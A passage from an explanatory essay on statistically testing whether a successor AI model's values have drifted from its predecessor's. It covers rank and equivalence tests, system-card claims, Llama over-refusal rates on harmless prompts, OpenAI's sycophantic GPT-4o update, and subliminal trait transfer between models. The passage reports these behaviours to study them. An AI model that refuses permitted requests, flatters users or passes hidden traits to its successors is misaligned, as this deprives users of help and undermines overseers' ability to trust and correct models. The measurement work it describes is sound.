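The $t$ threshold still relies on the bell curve, and it can fail badly when runs fall into distinct groups. A rank test doesn't need any particular curve. If the successor is just another draw from the predecessor's recipe, then each of the $k+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest deception rate. The chance that the successor comes out highest is

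$$P = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the successor differs from 19 reruns only by chance, the probability that it deceives more often than all of them is 1 in 20, or 5%. Such a result is therefore significant at the 5% level, provided the developer stated beforehand that a rise in deception was the concern. With three reruns, the same outcome would happen by luck a quarter of the time. If the developer would count a fall as well as a rise, the test needs 39 reruns to stay at the 5% level. Choosing the direction after seeing the results doubles the false-alarm rate, and the error is easy to miss.

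The test gains generality by ignoring how large a difference is. If the reruns deceive in 4% to 6% of cases, a successor that deceives in 60% gets the same p-value as one that deceives in 6.1%. With only five reruns, that p-value is 17%, though hardly anyone would attribute the jump to 60% to ordinary variation.

Nineteen reruns are necessary only because there is a single successor. With $m$ runs of the successor's recipe, the probability that all of them rank above all $k$ predecessor runs by chance is one divided by the number of ways to choose $m$ models from $k+m$. With three runs of each recipe, there are 20 ways, so complete separation reaches the 5% level with six runs in total instead of 20. However, a moderate drift will often leave some overlap, and with three runs of each recipe, any overlap makes the result non-significant.

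A significant rank test shows that the successor doesn't behave like another run of the old recipe, but the new recipe's average may not be higher. A new recipe with the same average but a much wider spread would also produce extreme models more often.

### Testing many dispositions at once

Developers test successor models for dozens of dispositions, and each test can raise a false alarm. If a developer tests 20 independent dispositions at the 5% level and none has drifted, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

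The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 dispositions each test uses a level of 0.25%. The threshold for two single models with a known spread rises from $2.77s$ to about $4.3s$. With an estimated spread it rises much more steeply, from $3.04\,\hat s$ to $7.4\,\hat s$ with five reruns and from $2.37\,\hat s$ to $4.3\,\hat s$ with ten. The rank test becomes impractical because it would need 399 reruns.

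Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when dispositions move together, as they probably do. A run that produces an unusually cautious model may refuse more, hedge more and flatter less, so 20 tests of that model contain much less than 20 tests' worth of luck. A developer with enough reruns can take this into account by giving each model one number:

1. For each disposition, compute the average and standard deviation over all the models, successor included.
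2. For each model, record how many standard deviations it lies from the average on its most unusual disposition, in either direction.
3. Check whether the successor has the largest number.

Without any drift, the successor ranks first among 20 models 5% of the time, regardless of how many dispositions the developer tests or how they are related, so 19 reruns are enough again. Ranking first shows that the successor is unusual in at least one disposition. The most unusual disposition is the natural place to look, but the developer should confirm it with a second test on fresh prompts and a second run.

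It also helps to choose in advance the two or three dispositions that matter most, such as deception and cooperation with misuse. The developer can then divide the whole 5% false-positive allowance among those and treat differences in any others as suspicions to follow up.

### Making the developer show sameness

In all these tests, the developer assumes that nothing has drifted unless the data strongly indicate otherwise. This gives developers an incentive to do few reruns, because the threshold is then high and almost any successor will pass. A report of "no significant difference" may mean only that the developer did too few reruns to detect one.

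Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, so the developer must show that any drift is acceptably small. The developer first sets a margin $M$, the largest acceptable drift, and the null hypothesis is that the recipes differ by at least $M$ in either direction. To reject it, the developer computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the recipes and checks that all of it lies between $-M$ and $+M$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the developer tests each direction separately at the 5% level.

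With one model per recipe and Chang and colleagues' spread, the interval extends 8 points on each side, so the developer couldn't show that the recipes agree to within 5 points even if predecessor and successor refused at exactly the same rate. With three base models per recipe, the interval extends 4.6 points on each side, so the developer could show agreement to within 5 points only if the observed refusal rates were nearly identical.

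Suppose the margin is 3 points. With eight base models per recipe, the developer could show that the recipes differ by less than this only if the two averages came out almost identical. To have an 80% chance of showing it when the recipes really are the same, the developer would need about 23 base models per recipe. Few developers of large models will ever pretrain that many, so few will be able to justifiably claim that a new recipe leaves a model's values unchanged.

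A claim about the two released models is far easier to support, because it only has to account for measurement noise. With enough prompts and answers, the developer can show that the deployed successor's refusal rate on a certain type of request is within 1 percentage point of its predecessor's.

### When reruns are too expensive

Few groups could afford to repeat even the 7-billion-parameter runs of Madaan and colleagues, and current commercial models are much larger. Developers therefore need substitutes for complete reruns, but most of the cheap ones leave out some source of variation.

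A developer can repeat every stage of the training recipe with smaller models, but nobody knows how $s$ changes with size. Small models may be more useful for estimating the recipe effect. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) ranked 25 pretraining datasets using models of 60 million to 750 million parameters and checked whether the ranking held at 1 billion. It held more often on benchmarks where the spread between the datasets' scores was large relative to the random movement of scores late in training. The ratio of that spread to that movement explained 63% of the variance between benchmarks in how well the ranking held. All the benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics or code. Some dispositions, such as strategic deception, may be nearly absent from small models and so impossible to measure there.

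Repeating only the post-training is affordable for many developers, but it leaves out the luck of pretraining.

Late branches are copies of a partly trained model that the developer finishes training separately, with different data orders. A branch that starts 80% of the way through takes a fifth of the compute of a full run. But a run may have settled into its basin long before then, as Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers did. In that case, only early branches would capture most of the variation, and they take nearly as much compute as full runs.

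Neighbouring checkpoints cost nothing extra, since developers save them anyway. Heineman and colleagues make the best case for using them. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed in their initial weights and ten that differed in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run. The correlation was strong, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. They therefore define a benchmark's noise as the relative standard deviation of the last $n$ checkpoints:

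$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar m)^2}$$

where $m_i$ is the score of checkpoint $i$ and $\bar m$ is the average.

This works for their purpose of finding noisy benchmarks, but it doesn't give a noise floor, because the correlation can be high whether checkpoints vary half as much as runs or a tenth as much. A developer would need a factor to convert checkpoint variation into run variation, and the factor for arithmetic may be wrong for honesty. Measurements by Kishino and colleagues suggest that checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differ much less than runs with different seeds. Dividing by the average also makes small changes in rare behaviours look large. If a model deceives in 0.1% of cases, a change of 0.1 percentage points between checkpoints is as large as the average.

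Estimates from repeated post-training, late branches and neighbouring checkpoints will usually put the noise floor too low. If a difference is smaller than the spread between post-training seeds alone, it is also smaller than the full floor, and the developer has no evidence of drift. A larger difference may or may not exceed the full floor. Estimates from smaller models could be too low or too high.

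### What system cards report

Developers publish comparisons between a new model and its predecessor in system cards, the documents that accompany the new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, compares it with Claude Opus 5. According to its summary, the new model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and on influence operations. Its election integrity results were slightly lower but "within the margin of error".

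The summary doesn't state the size of that margin or which sources of variation it includes. If it covers only measurement noise, as such margins usually do, the result means only that the test didn't show Opus 5.5 to be worse than Opus 5 on election integrity. It doesn't establish that the two are equally good or indicate whether another training run with the same recipe would have scored lower or higher.

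Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the model Anthropic's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its evaluations are of the final snapshot from training. When assessing catastrophic risks, Anthropic also generally tests several earlier snapshots and considers the trend along with the release candidate, so it could already compare neighbouring checkpoints. The table of contents of the almost 200-page card lists no section on repeated training.

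Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claimed the best scores of any model to date on the same kind of audit. The audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios, which keeps measurement noise small but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

The missing run-to-run spread matters little to someone deciding whether to use Opus 5.5, because they will get that particular model, however chance affected its training. It becomes a problem when people draw conclusions about training, for instance that a new method made the models more honest, or that a regression on surveillance requests came from a particular change and will disappear when the developer reverses it. A series of models that each score better than the last is some evidence that the training recipes are improving, since chance would otherwise have to produce a better score every time. The evidence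 would be stronger if the cards listed every test in the series, including those where the newer model did worse.

In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions increased uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. No number of reruns would measure this uncertainty, because it is about what the existing models may do rather than how much runs vary.

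Claims that a new model resembles its predecessor deserve as much scrutiny as claims of improvement. The Opus 5.5 card describes performance on its standard safeguards tests as "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for that model, the blogger thezvi judged the model's alignment to be similar to that of previous models. Both claims may well be right about the released models, but extending either to the training recipes would require a stated margin and an equivalence test with several training runs.

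### From 6.62% to 8.61%

Meta's Llama models illustrate how a very precise measurement can fail to show whether values have drifted. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refuse harmless prompts. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of the harmless prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%.

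The test has more than 100,000 harmless prompts, so the 95% intervals on the two refusal rates are only ±0.14 and ±0.16 points. The rates differ by 1.99 points, with a margin of about 0.21. A second grading model from another family put Llama-3.1-8B's rate at 8.71%, so the choice of grader hardly mattered for that model. Measurement noise is far too small to explain the difference, and Llama-3.1-8B does refuse more than Llama-2-7B on prompts like these.

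But Al Hasan and Biswas had only one model from each generation. Nobody outside Meta knows what a second run of either recipe would have scored, and the ±0.16 doesn't measure variation between runs. The difference exceeds $2.77s$ only if $s$ is below 0.72 points. If runs of Llama vary on this measure as little as the mathematics models in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, the threshold is about 0.8 points and the rise indicates drift. If they vary as much as Chang and colleagues' models did on harmless requests, the threshold is 12.5 points and the rise is well within the range expected by chance. Neither threshold is reliable for Llama, because the first is based on skill at mathematics rather than a disposition to refuse, and the second is based on much smaller models that answered different prompts.

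Llama-3-8B, the generation in between, refused 17.08% of the same harmless prompts, so the rate rose by more than 10 points and then fell by more than 8. A gradual drift towards caution between the two end points would not explain this rise and fall. Either the training recipes differed a great deal, or runs vary a great deal, or both.

The direction of the measured difference also depends on the test. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused less than Llama-2-7B on each of three other collections of harmless prompts.

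| Harmless prompts from | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.62% | 17.08% | 8.61% |
| OR-Bench | 10.38% | 11.12% | 3.67% |
| BOLD | 8.87% | 2.80% | 0.53% |
| XSTest | 9.78% | 4.22% | 3.78% |

Quoting only the first row would suggest that Llama had become more likely to refuse harmless prompts, but the other three rows show the opposite.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal is more stable within model families than between them, and that post-training objectives probably affect it more than architecture does. They acknowledge that they had too few generations for statistical significance (p = 0.07 for over-refusal). Their conclusion may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of a family's post-training from random variation between runs, because each generation contributes only one run at each size.

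Only Meta could test whether the rise in refusals on ToxiGen is drift, because it hasn't published the data needed to repeat the training. It would have to predict in advance that the newer recipe produces more refusals, then train three models with each recipe. The rise would count as drift at the 5% level if all three newer models refused more than all three older ones.

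## Whether differences below the noise floor can be ignored

Few developers will train several models with each recipe, so many comparisons between a predecessor and its successor will end with a difference below the noise floor. There is a simple argument for ignoring such differences:

1. A difference below the floor could just as well have come from rerunning the old recipe.
2. If a rerun could have produced it, the difference is no evidence of value drift.
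3. Without evidence of value drift, the developer has no reason to act.

The argument for ignoring these differences has some merit. Kirouane and Petrocheilos reached five wrong conclusions by explaining differences that a new seed could have produced. Adjusting a recipe in response to chance differences can also do harm. Suppose a recipe's runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, and after each release the developer adjusts the recipe by exactly the amount the last model missed its target. Each adjustment corrects for a chance error that would not have recurred, so the next model has the reverse of that error plus a new one. The standard deviation around the target rises from 3 points to $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2.

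Still, each step of the argument has exceptions, and some of them matter a great deal for values.

### When another test separates the models

A noise floor applies to one score on one test. Two models that are indistinguishable on that score can differ widely on another, and an average over many dispositions is especially likely to hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of alignment on a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The overall score did not change, although the model had become about 18 points less aligned on questions about self-interest, or 12 points with freshly written questions. If the seven dimensions have equal weight, an 18-point change in one of them moves the average by only 2.6 points.

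A more detailed scale doesn't necessarily help. Kaplan also had a second grader score answers from 1 to 7 for the model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice, whose 30-point drop appeared only with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, its score differed from the comparison model's by only 0.02, because 97% of the comparison model's answers already had the top score.

Kaplan also measured the networks' internal activations. On a scale where training on fully harmful data produces a shift of 100%, the power-seeking reading moved 71% in the model trained on three-quarters harmful data. With one-quarter harmful data it moved 20%, but two training seeds differed by 16% on this trait, so that shift is barely distinguishable from the effect of changing the seed. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would have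 made the 20% shift look reliable. Harmless training on correct advice also moved the power-seeking reading, by about twice as much as the harmful content then added.

Comparing answers prompt by prompt has the same limitation, because models trained with the same recipe can abstain on quite different questions, as in *What the Abstention Option Measures*. A developer who switches to a finer measure therefore needs to score reruns with that measure too. Trying one measure after another also raises the risk of false alarms, just as testing many dispositions does.

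Some changes don't appear in a recipe's average. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, on tasks that were new to the base model. The models' language drifted further than under supervised fine-tuning. Models trained from the same base on the same task with different seeds also became less legible to one another, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. If a value behaved like this, half the runs might become more cautious and half less, leaving the average unchanged. This would not count as value drift under the definition of drift as a change in the average. A developer would have to look at the spread between runs to see that the recipe had made the value unstable.

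### Weak evidence and prior expectations

A difference below the noise floor can be weak evidence of drift. Suppose a successor's refusal rate is 3 points lower than its predecessor's, and the floor is 9.5 points. That result is slightly more probable if the new training recipe lowers refusals by 5 points than if it has no effect, because 3 is closer to 5 than to 0.

How much one should conclude depends on what one expected beforehand. Let $d$ be the observed difference, $s$ the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, and $\tau$ the typical size of the drift that such a change of recipe causes, with rises and falls equally likely. If everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate of the drift is

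$$\hat\Delta = d \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 2s^2}$$

In Chang and colleagues' refusal experiment, $s$ was 3.44 points and two pretraining datasets typically differed by about 5 points. If a successor's change in data is comparable to switching between those datasets, $\tau$ is about 5 points. If that successor then refuses harmful requests 6 points less often, the best estimate of the drift is 3 points. The probability that the new recipe lowers refusals at all is about 81%, even though the difference is well below the noise floor of 9.5 points. For a minor update with a $\tau$ of 1 point, the same 6-point difference would give an estimate of only 0.2 points and a probability of 60%.

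The typical drift is hard to estimate for commercial models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four model families by how often hostile prompts succeeded. The overall success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Within the GPT family, it rose by 18% for prompts with images and fell by 4% for text-only prompts. So change between releases seems normal, and its direction is hard to predict. These figures include run-to-run variability, so they probably overstate how much the training recipes drifted.

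A result of "no difference" also means little if the test could not have found one. Medical researchers face this problem in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one. *Through the looking glass* explains that such a trial can succeed because it cannot tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. The European Medicines Agency therefore suggests adding a placebo group where possible, so researchers can check whether the trial detects a treatment known to work.

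A tester of AI models can do something similar by deliberately making a copy of the predecessor worse. Kaplan did this with measured doses of harmful advice. With reasoning on, the self-interest test failed to detect any dose up to 75%, so a clean result for a successor under those conditions would have been almost worthless.

### Noisier recipes have higher floors

If developers ignore differences below the noise floor, a recipe whose runs vary more will pass more easily. Suppose a new recipe raises the share of harmful requests that models answer by an average of 5 percentage points. If runs of both recipes have a standard deviation of 2 points, the floor is 5.5 points, and a single comparison exceeds it 42% of the time. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the floor is 16.6 points, and a single comparison exceeds it only 9% of the time.

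The noisier recipe is also more dangerous, because about one run in twenty would produce a model at least 15 points worse than the old average, compared with fewer than one in a million under the steadier recipe. A developer who updates the noise floor with each new recipe could therefore loosen the standard without intending to.

Equivalence testing avoids this because the developer sets a margin in advance, and more noise then makes the test harder to pass. But it doesn't protect against an evaluation that makes the two models look alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes how this happens in medicine. If 10% of participants switch to the other treatment and researchers still count them in their original groups, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Testing a reasoning model only with its reasoning on could similarly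 hide a difference between models.

### The model that users get

Even if the difference is due entirely to chance, users get this particular successor, not the average of all the models its training recipe could produce, as in the case of the twin successors. If its refusal rate on harmful requests is 6 percentage points lower, it answers 60,000 more of every million such requests.

The noise floor is still useful because it helps the developer choose a remedy. Training the same recipe again will probably fix a change that is mostly luck, but the developer has to change the recipe if the change is mostly drift. In the example with Chang and colleagues' figures, the best estimate is that 3 of the 6 points come from the recipe, 1.5 from the successor's luck and 1.5 from the predecessor's. Retraining the successor would therefore recover only about 1.5 points on average.

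Hardly any difference in rare, severe behaviour is small enough to ignore. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a chemical weapon in one of every million answers, and its successor does so in three. Both would almost certainly score zero on a test of 1,000 prompts, but over a billion answers the successor would give such instructions about 3,000 times instead of about 1,000.

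Developers can partly close this gap with much larger tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing its last answer and having the candidate model write a new one. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded predictions of how often it would show each of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Across several GPT-5 releases, predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change better than testing with deliberately difficult prompts did.

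OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, such behaviour could still occur up to 5,000 times a day. For the worst behaviours, developers have to search for failures deliberately, and a single confirmed case may be reason enough to act.

### Choosing which run to release

A run effect has no preferred direction when the developer releases whatever model comes out. That changes when the developer trains several models and releases the one that does best on some score. If the score has a correlation $r$ with a disposition, the released model will on average differ from its recipe's average by

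$$r \times c_k \times \sigma_b$$

where $c_k$ is how many standard deviations the best of $k$ runs typically lies above the average: 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Suppose users rate flattering models more highly, with a correlation of 0.5, and flattery varies between runs by 3 points. A developer who releases the best-rated of five models gets one that flatters 1.7 points more than average. The noise floor for single runs is 8.3 points, so nobody would notice.

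User ratings can influence releases, as OpenAI's launch of its sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI was deciding whether to release one update, not choosing among reruns, but the same preference for higher ratings could affect both decisions.

If the developer selects the predecessor and the successor in the same way, and their luck is independent, both results are 1.7 points too favorable and the bias cancels in the comparison. If successors inherit their predecessors' luck, the bias grows by about 1.7 points with every generation.

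Selection can also help the developer, for instance when they choose the most honest run. Part of that run's lead over the others will be measurement noise, so the developer should test the chosen model again on fresh prompts.

### Drift over many generations

Small changes can add up even if each comparison looks harmless. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Its use then grew with each of the next releases.

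Suppose each generation's recipe raises the rate of some behaviour by 1 point, run effects are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and measurement noise is negligible. Two neighbouring models then differ by 1 point plus the difference between their run effects, and the noise floor is $1.96 \times 3\sqrt{2} = 8.3$ points. The difference will exceed this floor 5.6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no drift. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could therefore keep missing the drift indefinitely.

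Comparing each model with a fixed ancestor, generation 0, changes the result. After $n$ generations the difference is

$$D_n = n + b_n - b_0$$

By generation $n$, the drift has grown to $n$ points, but the difference still contains only two run effects, so the floor stays at 8.3 points. The drift exceeds the floor from the ninth generation on.

Now suppose that each successor fully inherits its predecessor's run effect and adds one of its own. The ancestor's luck is in every model and cancels, but all the later luck remains:

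$$D_n = n + b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n$$

The variances add up, so chance alone gives this difference a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{n}$ points. The drift exceeds the 95% threshold when

$$n > 1.96 \times 3\sqrt{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sqrt{n} > 5.88 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > 34.6$$

The drift takes 35 generations to reach the threshold, or about 36 if one rounds 1.96 up to 2. Even then, a single comparison would exceed the threshold only about half the time, because run-to-run variation can make the measured drift smaller or larger than the true drift.

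Full inheritance makes drift harder to prove and is also worse for users. By the ninth generation, the accumulated run-to-run variation has a standard deviation of 9 points, as large as the drift. A developer who kept using the floor of 8.3 points would find a "significant" difference from the ancestor 36% of the time even if no recipe had any effect.

Real inheritance is probably partial. If each model keeps a share $h$ of its predecessor's accumulated luck, and the ancestor's own luck built up in the same way, the standard deviation of the difference is

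$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3^2}{1-h^2}\,(1-h^n)}$$

| Share of luck inherited | Generations until the drift exceeds the threshold | Threshold at that point (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 18 | 17.6 |
| 100% | 35 | 34.8 |

If each model inherits half of the previous model's chance variation, detection is delayed by only one generation. The long delay occurs only if nearly all of the variation is inherited, so it matters how faithfully a model's behaviour carries over to the next.

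### How behaviour passes through training data

The goblins illustrate the most direct route, in which a model's answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A habit that began by chance could spread the same way.

OpenAI could filter the data for the offending words, but other traits may pass from one model to another without leaving anything to filter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model was told to be obsessed with cats and then continued number sequences. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

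Subliminal learning also works with ordinary prose. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student on the paraphrases raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, in clusters, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's trait could miss what the student learned.

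How much of this applies to successors is uncertain. These experiments gave the teacher a strong, deliberate preference, while a run effect might be a shift of only 3 points. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, subliminal learning may matter much less when developers train all of a model's weights.

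A model's quirks could also reach its successor through what people write about the model online, even if the successor has a new base model. Forethought cites experiments on a related effect, in which models read descriptions of misbehaving AIs, inferred that they were AIs themselves, and behaved worse. Post-training removed most of this effect, but not all.

Chance differences between runs can also grow when a model helps produce its own training data. Suppose a model writes many answers, a grader keeps the half it scores highest, and the model trains on those. If the answers vary in flattery with a standard deviation of $v$, and the grader's scores have a correlation $r$ with flattery, the kept answers differ from the average answer by about $0.8\,r\,v$. Two runs of one recipe might start with correlations of +0.05 and −0.05 because their answers differ slightly. With $v$ at 10 points,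 flattery rises by 0.4 points per round in one run and falls by 0.4 in the other. If the model fully adopts the average of the kept answers and nothing else changes, the two runs are 8 points apart after ten rounds. The correlation would probably change as the answers do, so the first round may predict the final result poorly.

### Comparing with a fixed ancestor

In medicine, gradual loss across a series of comparisons is called bio-creep. Even if drug B is not much worse than drug A, and drug C is not much worse than drug B, drug C may be considerably worse than drug A. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing the acceptable margin at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo, not only on the latest comparison.

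For AI models, this means keeping an old model's weights and testing it alongside each new successor, with the same prompts, settings and grader. The developer also has to record which changes were deliberate, since a successor should differ from the old model in some ways. If the developer allows a total of 5 points of unintended change from the old model, a drift of 1 point per generation reaches that limit in five generations, even if no single step was detectable.

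If run effects are independent, the developer can detect a rise sooner by fitting a straight line to all the scores than by comparing only the ancestor and the latest model. With the same figures as before, the rise would become significant after seven generations on average instead of nine. If run effects are inherited, the line is misleading, because accumulated luck can look like a steady trend.

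The ancestor is also only one run. If it came out 5 points low, every later model will look 5 points too high, and adding generations won't average this out. Repeating the ancestor's recipe many times and averaging the results would remove this error and lower the threshold from 8.3 to 5.9 points, so six generations would be enough. An old model is often much cheaper to retrain than the current one, so rerunning it is a good use of a limited budget.
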